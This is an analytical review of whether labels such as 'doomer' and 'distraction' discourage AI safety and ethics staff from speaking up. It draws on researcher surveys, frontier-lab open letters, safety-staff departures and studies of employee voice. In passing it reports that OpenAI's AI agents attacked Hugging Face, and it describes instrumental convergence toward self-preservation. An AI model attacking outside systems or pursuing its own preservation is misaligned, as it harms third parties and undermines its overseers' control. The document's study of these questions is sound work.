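To look for decoupling, an investigator could ask whether product managers know the ethics team exists, whether reviews happen before or after developers train a model, and whether any product changed as a result. Raman and colleagues had good grounds to call their data science assignment an act of ethics-washing, because no answer to the discussion question could have changed the grade. An investigator can test a corporate review the same way, by asking whether it could have ended differently.

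Outsiders seldom have the information to judge whether a charge of ethics-washing is fair. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a team that quietly stopped three harmful products looks the same to outsiders as a team that stopped none. Companies choose this secrecy, sometimes for good commercial reasons, and their ethics staff lose credibility as a result. A company could respond to the charge by publishing how many reviews led to a change, a delay or a cancellation.

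The charge of ethics-washing becomes a label when no evidence would make the critic withdraw it. If a critic assumes that a company without an ethics team is negligent and that one with a team is covering something up, the critic learns nothing from whether the team exists. Gebru's complaint about Amazon was better because she named a grant, a product and a dispute over a study, and Amazon could have answered each point.

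### The "distraction" charge

Ethics and safety researchers also accuse one another of working on the wrong problem. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out the main accusation on each side without deciding between them.

The "Distraction Argument" comes from critics of safety research. They argue that talent, funding and attention are finite, and that spending them on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Those people then have to wait for justice until a speculative danger has been dealt with. The "Scoping Argument" criticises demands for justice or inclusion. It holds that, from an engineer's point of view, these demands can be too general to act on because they don't specify how to change a model or its training.

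Each argument has a weak point. The distraction argument works only if the two causes draw on the same resources. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research, in which case ethics researchers lost nothing. Front-page space and legislators' time are closer to fixed, so the argument is stronger there. Even then, it counts against the catastrophe forecast only if catastrophe is unlikely, which is what the two sides disagree about. The scoping argument is fair when a critic offers only a slogan, but some harms have no technical remedy. If a company is selling a tool to people who will misuse it, the specific recommendation may be to stop selling it, even if that decision is outside an engineer's job.

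In published debate, the word "distraction" can serve as a label that lets a listener set a warning aside without deciding whether it is true. An executive could use it against both ethics and safety staff, telling ethics staff that the future is what matters and safety staff that customers have problems today.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two groups are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. A few authors provided most of the connections between the groups, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share to 90.7%.

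The separation is real, but the classification makes it hard to say how deep it is. Roytburg and Miller counted an author as "mixed" if any of the author's papers matched keywords from both lists, or if the author had papers on each side. By that standard, 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning they had at least used the other side's vocabulary. Co-authorship also depends on ordinary factors such as who works nearby. The figures don't show that anyone refused to collaborate because they thought the other field was a distraction.

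Inside a company, the division between safety and ethics may decide who attends which meetings. Interviewees told Metcalf and colleagues that it was hard to say where ethics belonged in the company, because legal, policy, safety and product design all seemed close to it. If safety and ethics are separate teams with separate managers, a product team can satisfy one and ignore the other. None of these studies records safety and ethics staff calling each other's work a distraction in a company meeting.

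### Who is missing from the studies

The people who agreed to talk are probably not typical. Ali and colleagues interviewed about one in six of those they contacted. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns, and four participants refused to be recorded. The most frightened employees may therefore be missing, which would make the findings too mild. But people with a complaint also have more reason to agree to an interview, so contented ethics staff may be missing too. Nobody can tell which effect is larger.

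The researchers also heard far more from ethics staff about product managers than from product managers about ethics staff. A product manager might remember that in the same meetings the ethics team arrived late, could not say what it wanted and made no recommendation. Gabriel, an ethics specialist in Ali and colleagues' study, conceded that late suggestions understandably annoy product teams, but asked why the teams had come to the review so late.

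The companies studied are a poor match for the disputes over "doomer" and "decel". They include consulting firms, a streaming service and large technology companies with thousands of employees, and most of the interviewees worked on fairness, privacy or harmful content. The researchers usually hid the companies' names, so a frontier laboratory could be among them, but none of the studies focuses on one. At a frontier company, many colleagues may share the safety staff's fears, as Jasmine Sun found among researchers in San Francisco. Safety staff there may also train the models they warn about, which gives them technical standing that ethics staff elsewhere often lacked. But the pressure to launch is at least as strong, and no one has shown that shared fears last any better than the goodwill that Sam described when a deadline nears.

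Researchers have done long fieldwork at NASA and in a nuclear weapons laboratory, but Widder and colleagues think it may be harder in companies, which don't face the same public oversight. The access Anthropic has promised METR's staff would put outsiders inside the company, but to do this kind of fieldwork they would also need permission to write about its meetings, not just its models.

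## Surveys, signatures and departures

People who call someone a doomer usually imply that few serious people share the view. Researchers can check this by counting how many do, which they can't do from interviews with a couple of dozen ethics staff. The answer depends on whether "doomer" means anyone who worries about an AI catastrophe or only those who think one is very likely.

### How worried AI researchers are

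AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

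In one question, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

By this count, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is typical of her profession, and a colleague who calls her a doomer to suggest that she is a crank is wrong about how common her estimate is. A researcher who puts it above 80% is in a minority, since only a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Researchers can still find a typical estimate alarming. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers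 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

The percentages are opinions about something that has never happened, and answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. The respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound nearly the same.

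Non-response is a bigger problem. About 760 people gave an estimate of at least 10%, which is less than 4% of those invited. Some of the people who ignored the email surely also think the risk is more than negligible, but people who care about the subject may well have been more likely to answer. Staff at frontier companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its addresses. The survey is therefore better evidence about the wider profession than about the staff who sit in launch meetings.

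Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is much smaller but asked about reasons. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two-thirds of the 111 participants were academics, and 87 reached the final third of the questions. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes someone who holds both.

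Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People in industry rejected the statement slightly more firmly than the safety researchers did (an average of 1.86 against 2.14). This conflicts with the idea that engineers despise safety work, but the groups were tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them answered. The industry group seems to have had 14 members, and Field did not ask whether they worked at frontier companies.

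Field also tested how well participants knew AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract overstates this when it says that only 21% had heard of it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Participants who knew the term were more likely to disagree that the risks are overstated, but this is weak support because the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to read about it.

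Field had each participant read a short passage, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions barely changed, even though some of the passages argued for taking AI risk seriously. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that sceptics only need to hear the argument. One participant objected to a passage that extrapolated from past trends: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This is the "not real science" charge, and the participant made it in an anonymous questionnaire, where there was no audience to impress.

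Both surveys predate the Hugging Face attack. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major danger to humanity within five years, while almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development counted alongside those who wanted to slow it. A sample of 103 can't show how much opinion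 changed after the attack, especially as nobody had put the same questions to the same people before it.

No one seems to have published a survey that asks staff at frontier companies whether they are afraid to speak up. The nearest thing is a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade filmed 22 interviews and had published 12, all with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented. People who are afraid to speak are also unlikely to agree to a filmed interview.

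Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October described a new fear of speaking up. The company, however, calls its internal debates about safety "often spirited and highly critical".

### The 2024 letter

In June 2024, 13 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. They asked for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail. According to Verma and Tiku in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, the signers said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They also said whistleblower laws did not help because those laws cover illegal acts, and most of the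 risks they feared were not yet regulated.

According to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*, seven of the letter's signers had left OpenAI, and four still worked there and stayed anonymous. The other two were a former DeepMind researcher and Nanda, the only current employee of any company to sign by name. He was careful to say that he had no complaint about his present or past employers, in a statement printed in The Independent's *OpenAI workers warn that AI could cause ‘human extinction’*.

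The letter had only thirteen signatures, but far more people may have agreed with it. It was about the agreements that kept people from speaking, so signing was a risk for the people it was meant to help.

The same restrictions weakened the warning, because an employee who may not disclose her evidence looks much like one who has none. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that unconvinced readers would see "AI doomers" once again forecasting disaster without compelling evidence. The columnist sympathised with the signers but complained that they did not tie their fears to particular products or decisions. That criticism passes the test of being one a speaker could act on, except that these speakers had signed promises not to.

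### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next large letter drew about a hundred times as many signatures. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up development beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

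On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed.

The dismissed researchers have also said that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July. This is almost certainly "Pacing the Frontier". Wang calls that letter a petition, and OpenAI staff made up 29% of its signers on launch day. If that share held, about 400 of the final 1,386 signers came from OpenAI.

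The share of staff who signed is less impressive than the total. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all frontier company staff had signed, about twice what Trask's headcounts imply. The LinkedIn totals include many people in sales, recruitment and administration, a few of whom did sign, so the share among researchers is probably higher.

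The signers' seniority makes the label "fringe" harder to use. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People who build products or more capable models also signed, such as Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and several OpenAI staff who work on the early stages of training. A safety researcher who says that the industry may need to slow down can now point out that the person in charge of the research agrees.

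She can't use the list to show that the signers share her forecast of catastrophe, because the text doesn't mention extinction. thezvi thinks the organisers deliberately left it vague so that people with different fears could sign. One OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, reassured "my accelerationist followers" that he was against stopping and would fight a permanent pause. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the text played down the danger. The letter kept its signatures by leaving out what Soares most wanted to say, and a letter that both men could have signed would say very little.

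The statement was also fairly safe to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman saying that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Even so, 267 of the 1,134 launch-day signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or what people would call them, but they may also have wanted to avoid online abuse or not yet known that their employer would approve. The list doesn't include their reasons.

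Several people who spoke out that September had signed in July, including Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch. Signing a mild version of the worry alongside a thousand colleagues may have made it easier for them to state the stronger version alone.

It is harder to interpret why employees didn't sign. More than nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not, although their chief executive did. Some must have disagreed, while others were on holiday, never saw the request, or dislike signing things.

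### Do worried staff think they are alone?

Students who don't understand a lecture often sit quietly because nobody else has raised a hand. Each assumes that the others are quiet because they understand. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group privately hold a view but each thinks that most of the others don't.

This could make a label effective even where hardly anyone believes in it. Suppose 60% of a product team would privately like to postpone a launch for a week, but each of them guesses that only 20% would. None of them wants to be the only one called a doomer, so nobody speaks, and they all take the silence as confirmation of their guess. A single joke about doomers could sustain this misperception, because no one would challenge it.

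To show that this happens in an AI company, a survey would have to ask employees both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. It would be evidence if employees reported much more worry than they attributed to their colleagues. None of the surveys above asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers, so a high level of private worry in them is not enough. Employees might know that half the office agrees with them and still keep quiet because the person who decides their bonus doesn't, in which case telling them the true numbers would not get them to speak up.

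The existing evidence is mixed. After "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Nanda said he was glad that this was a "consensus across labs". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI's future, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the letter. Both reactions suggest that at least some close observers had underestimated support, but Kokotajlo is an outsider, and the Hugging Face attack had probably changed opinions as well. The chat messages in which Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon suggest the opposite, at least for Anthropic, since those employees evidently already knew that others shared his view.

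In a different letter from 2026, employees deliberately tried to solve a related problem. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff urged limits on military uses of AI after Anthropic refused an arrangement with the American government that the other two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. The signatories wrote that the government's pressure worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Being uncertain about one another's views is a milder problem than being wrong about them, but a public list of names helps with both.

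People who doubt the risk may also hide their views. In a company whose founders fear catastrophe, an engineer who thinks the danger is overblown may stay quiet in meetings because he assumes everyone else believes in it. A survey that asked only about fear of seeming a doomer would miss him.

### Who left OpenAI

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that about 16 remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named ten of those who had left that year, including the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Nobody seems to have published a later count for OpenAI or any other frontier company.

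The estimate comes only from Kokotajlo, who had left in April. It also depends on who counts as safety staff. Kokotajlo said that some of the people who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI employed others on the safety of its existing products. A fair comparison would need the share of research and product staff who left in the same months. If a third of those staff had left, a safety group of 30 would lose about ten people at the same rate, and losing 14 would not be very surprising. If only a tenth had left, something was probably driving out safety staff in particular.

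Even that comparison could not show that a label caused people to leave. Kokotajlo said people were "individually giving up" and suspected that they thought OpenAI was close to building AGI and unready for it. He added that safety staff were "increasingly marginalized" and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. He did not mention anyone calling them doomers. OpenAI had also broken up its superalignment team in May, which gave people a reason to leave regardless of what their colleagues said. Rivals were also hiring. The 2026 list of signers shows Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, who all left OpenAI in 2024, working at Anthropic.

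Counts of departures don't distinguish researchers who left because colleagues stopped listening to them from those who left for a better laboratory. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask the people who left why they did, ideally before they had a new employer to consider, and ask the safety staff who stayed what they had put up with.

The departures may have affected the label more than the reverse. Kokotajlo observed that the majority's opinion shapes what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, along with people's incentives. When 14 out of 30 people leave, the 16 who remain hold the same opinions but have fewer colleagues who share them. A view that was merely unusual at OpenAI in January 2024 could have looked fringe by August without anyone there changing their mind.

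## Experiments and case studies from outside AI

We can't observe how many safety staff would have stayed at OpenAI in 2024 if nobody had used the word "doomer", but researchers can give two groups the same warning in a small experiment and change only what they hear about it or about the person who gave it. No one seems to have published such an experiment on the staff of an AI company. The closest ones used restaurant managers, students and people recruited online, and each tested only one or two of the steps between a label and a changed decision. Studies of climate scientists, bankers and rocket engineers cover decisions made in real organisations, but they have no comparison group.

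### Employees who kept quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them had at some point kept an important concern from their bosses. Their most common fear, mentioned by 30% of the 40, was that others would label them or see them negatively. Another 27.5% feared damage to their relationships, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. The labels they had in mind were "troublemaker", "tattletale" and "complainer".

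Milliken and colleagues used these answers to build a model that resembles the chain from "doomer" to a changed release, except that it forms a loop. Coworkers trust a labeled employee less and see her as less credible, so they leave her out of discussions and stop helping her. Her work suffers, and she loses more credibility. Milliken and colleagues call this part of the paper "speculative theory building". The model describes what employees expected to happen, and those who stayed silent never found out whether they were right.

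The interviews also bear on pluralistic ignorance. Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," one woman said. These employees already believed that others shared their concern, so an anonymous poll of their colleagues would not have helped them much.

Some employees had learned from their own experience to keep quiet. One man who suggested new ideas at a meeting said the senior managers "looked at me as if I was crazy", and he was careful afterwards. Others had learned by watching what happened to somebody else. A safety researcher could learn the same lesson from an executive's jokes about doomers.

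The 40 participants in a study of when people speak to their superiors were all part-time MBA students who volunteered, so the sample is small and not random. They mostly kept quiet about an incompetent colleague or boss, inefficient ways of working, or pay. Only 20% mentioned ethics or fairness, the category closest to a worry that a product will hurt the public.

### How managers treat people who object

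Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, tested whether such fears are justified. He separated "challenging voice", which tries to change a policy or practice, from "supportive voice", which defends it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies. In 281 restaurants, store managers who challenged more got worse performance ratings from their supervisors, and those who were more supportive got better ones. Poor performers might just complain more, so Burris had 45 MBA students and working professionals play the manager and read what an employee had said. They rated a challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer than a supportive one, and were less likely to accept the challenging employee's ideas. He found a similar pattern in 51 teams of four undergraduates who planned the supplies of an invented bookstore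 chain.

Troy Smith, Bradley Kirkman and three colleagues later measured how much power leaders were willing to hand over, which is closer to authority. NC State's release, *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025), describes their two studies. They surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks, and asked 528 American adults to imagine leading an employee who spoke up in a certain way. Leaders in both studies felt threatened by people who challenged them, and so gave them less power. The exception was an employee who also helped the leader a lot, for example with a heavy workload. The release gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how much power employees lost by challenging a leader.

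The exception may be relevant to safety staff who help build the models. By Karen Hao's account, OpenAI's Safety clan helped build them but still had limited say over how the company used the clan's work. Being useful may protect a researcher from suspicion without helping her win an argument about a launch.

Other researchers distinguish between suggesting improvements and pointing out problems. *The Social Consequences of Voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared the two among West Point cadets and in an experiment whose participants listened to a team meeting. People who suggested improvements gained status with their peers and were more likely to emerge as leaders, but only if they were men. Neither men nor women gained status by pointing out problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine) pooled earlier studies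 and found that people who suggest improvements tend to have better job performance, while people who point out problems tend to have worse. These are associations, so people who point out problems might do worse work, or their supervisors might rate them lower for speaking up.

Pointing out problems is most of a safety researcher's job. She can sometimes present a problem as a suggestion ("we could launch in June if we add this filter"), much as Kate, the doctoral student in ethics roles, talked to product teams about quality instead of fairness. She can't do that when the right advice is not to launch.

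Another study by Burris and colleagues, of 335 restaurant general managers and more than 7,000 employees, found that supervisors generally think better of employees who speak up, according to the FIU Center for Leadership's *Are you speaking up and being heard*. The exception was employees who thought they contributed a lot while their supervisors thought they contributed little. They received lower evaluations than people who hardly spoke. According to the Smith School of Business' *How to speak up at work without hurting your career*, employees who regularly made good suggestions looked more promotable to both peers and managers, however often they spoke and whether or not the rater liked them. Those who often made poor suggestions looked less promotable to their peers.

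A manager may mark down a safety researcher because he thinks her warnings are poor, and he may be right. But her warnings are harder to judge than a waiter's suggestion for a new way to take orders, which a restaurant manager can try for a week. A warning about how attackers might use a model next year can seem wrong for a long time before anyone finds out whether it was right.

A close relationship with the boss does not seem to solve the problem either. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that leaders were no more receptive to objections from employees they were close to, although the researchers had expected them to be.

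In these experiments, the people playing manager gave lower ratings to employees who raised challenges, although nobody had labeled those employees. A researcher who asks for a delay might therefore lose standing even in a company where nobody uses the word "doomer".

### Attacks on scientists, and the words "conspiracy theory"

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how attacking the person behind a scientific claim affects people's ratings of it. They showed 439 college students and then 199 American adults a series of claims by named scientists, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or unfamiliar, so that readers would not already have firm opinions about them. Some appeared alone and others with a criticism, and readers rated each one on a six-point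 scale.

The table gives the drop in belief as Cohen's d, which is the size of the change divided by how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Criticism | What readers learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | It had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fraud in this study | He made up some of its data | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fraud in earlier work | He made up data in another paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
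| Conflict of interest | The manufacturer had paid him for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Weak degree | His university had very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Criticism of the data did no more damage than criticism of a scientist's past or finances, contrary to what Barnes and colleagues had predicted. The charges about his degree and his sloppiness had effects too small to distinguish from zero.

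Of the charges in the experiment, sloppiness is the closest to "she's always been a doomer", since it reports what colleagues think of someone without saying why. Readers mostly ignored it. The charge of a conflict of interest is closer to David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was fear-mongering. If people who decide on AI releases react as these readers did, questioning someone's motives will discredit their warning more than calling them a pessimist.

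Managers at AI companies may not react that way, though. Barnes and colleagues mention a conflicting study by Wolters and others, in which scientists said methods mattered much more to a researcher's credibility than the source of funding did. Many of these managers have scientific training, and unlike the readers in the experiment, they can ask to see the data.

Another experiment, in Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, found no effect from a label that almost everybody assumes to be damaging. Wood gave 802 Americans the same mock news story about an invented political scandal in Canada. Half saw a headline that used the phrase "conspiracy theories", and the rest saw one that used "corruption allegations". On a seven-point scale, the accusations scored 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second (d = 0.07), a difference small enough to be chance. The sample was large enough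 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. In a smaller test with 150 people, general claims about government plots scored 2.46 out of 5 whether Wood called them "ideas" or "conspiracy theories".

One weakness is that "corruption allegations" is a loaded phrase too, and a comparison with a headline that had no loaded phrase might have given a different result. But later research also failed to find an effect. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which the choice of label made no difference to how believable or controversial people found a statement. The experiment seems to be part of the same project as the four studies in PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory* (2022), where Karen Douglas and her team proposed that people first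 find an idea hard to believe and then call it a conspiracy theory, rather than the reverse. A manager who says "doomer" only after a forecast has made him distrust the researcher would fit that pattern.

In *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?* (2024), Husting and Orr, whose theory Wood was testing, and the philosopher M Dentith complained that researchers treat Wood's paper as definitive. Husting and Orr have a theory to defend, but the complaint is fair, and Wood had called his experiments an initial examination. He suggested that the label might lower people's opinion of the conspiracy theorist but not of the theory. He also pointed out that his participants answered anonymously. In front of their peers, people might reject a claim for fear of looking like conspiracy theorists themselves.

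The participants in Barnes's and Wood's experiments received different kinds of information, so the results only look contradictory. A reader who learns that a scientist once made up data has reason to give his reports less weight. In the invented manager's Bayesian calculation, this lowers the likelihood ratio. A headline writer who calls some accusations "conspiracy theories" tells the reader almost nothing about whoever made them. The charge of sloppiness in Barnes's experiments was also vague, and it had as little effect as the headline in Wood's.

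On this reading, "doomer" will weaken a warning when listeners take it as evidence about the speaker, for example that she objects to every release. Her close colleagues already know whether she does, but an executive who has never met her doesn't, so the label could do more damage the further it spreads from her team. This is a guess based on two experiments whose participants had never met the person under attack. Both experiments examined only whether people believed a claim, not whether the person making it was invited to the next meeting.

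### Climate scientists and the charge of alarmism

Climate scientists have faced a label much like "doomer" for decades. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* covers 17 papers on these scientists' dealings with other people, and describes criticism from politicians, the media and denialists that some scientists found "relentless". Jeff Seeney, then deputy premier of Queensland, allegedly called climate change a "semi-religious belief", very close to the Mechanize founders' phrase about theology.

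Some historians and psychologists claim that such attacks made scientists understate the danger. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared forecasts with what happened later and concluded that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, had more often been too mild than too alarming. The panel's 2001 report, for example, implied that the sea would be rising by a little under 2 millimetres a year by 2006, but satellites measured more than 3. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it largely to scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion. Dramatic claims make scientists look unprofessional, so scientists want more evidence before making them.

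Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and others went further in *Seepage* (2015), arguing that opponents' talking points had leaked into the science itself. Scientists who constantly hear that they are alarmists may understate their findings to avoid confirming the stereotype. They may wrongly believe that most of their colleagues have doubts, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. And they may adjust what they write because they expect the public to believe an argument they themselves know is wrong. The paper's example was the slower rise in surface temperatures after 1998. Opponents of climate policy said global warming had stopped, and scientists who knew it hadn't began to publish papers about a "pause" or "hiatus".

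The example is open to dispute. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, objected that scientists study variations over a decade or so because they are interesting, and were already doing so. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues, including Michael Mann, argued that the slowdown was real and needed explaining. Opponents of climate policy have attacked Mann as much as anybody, so fear of the label doesn't obviously explain his interest.

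The broader claim has a similar problem. The panel's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice sheet flow out of its main sea-level figures because scientists could not yet model them. That choice may have reflected timidity or honesty about the models' limits. Forecasts can also be too high. Some newer climate models project warming that is too fast, and the panel gave them less weight in its 2021 report. Most importantly, nobody has compared these scientists with similar scientists who were not called alarmists. It is plausible that being called alarmists led them to lower their forecasts, but the evidence shows only that some forecasts were too low.

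AI safety researchers may have made a similar choice. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used an office robot as their example instead of a superintelligence because they wanted to avoid speculation, and it didn't take insults to make them cautious. If that caution led them to understate some danger, it will be hard to find out by how much, because researchers can't check predictions of extinction against a yearly measurement, as climate scientists can with sea level.

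### Risk managers in banks

Bank risk managers are a useful comparison for AI safety staff because their job is to worry about losses while their colleagues earn money by taking risks. Anette Mikes studied them in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), using Gieryn's idea of boundary-work. She wrote detailed case studies of two banks and carried out 53 further interviews at five others between 2001 and 2010.

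Some of the risk departments were enthusiastic about numbers. Their staff treated measurement as their expertise, extended it to more and more kinds of risk, and left business decisions to others. As a result, their figures had the standing of an independent method, but the staff had little say on anything the figures did not cover. Other departments were sceptical of models. Their staff relied on experience and judgement, warned top managers about emerging risks, and took part in discussions of strategy. This weakened their claim to be neutral experts, because it was harder to tell their work from management's.

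A safety team that sets a limit in advance, such as a hacking-test score above which the company will not release a model, works like the enthusiasts, while a head of safety who argues with the chief executive in person works like the sceptics. Most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had neither kind of influence.

Mikes's evidence comes largely from the risk staff themselves, who may overrate their own influence. Their influence also doesn't show that they were right. Top managers listened to the sceptics, but if the sceptics were mistaken, this left the managers worse off. Still, her study is the best evidence from any industry that the way a group draws its boundary can change what it gets to decide, even when nobody uses insults.

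### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers can also have a judgement that they can't turn into a measurement. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a teleconference with NASA about the launch of Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal them in time. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past a ring. The engineers recommended not launching below that temperature.

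NASA's managers answered that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was to blame. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, said the soot from the cold launch had been much blacker, but he could not put a number on the danger. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The Thiokol group left the line to confer, and one of its senior managers told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then decided in favour of launching, without a vote from the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

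In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people involved were following the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers at NASA were expected to support any technical claim with numbers. Thiokol's engineers shared that standard and knew that their case against launching fell short of it. For years both organisations had also inspected damaged O-rings after flights and judged the damage acceptable, until it came to seem normal. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance".

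Her account is relevant to the step where the burden of proof moves. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers usually had to show that a rocket was safe to launch, but that night they had to prove it was not. Nobody on the call seems to have called them alarmists or questioned their ability. The remark about hats came closest to a label, but it made the decision one for managers without damaging the engineers' reputation.

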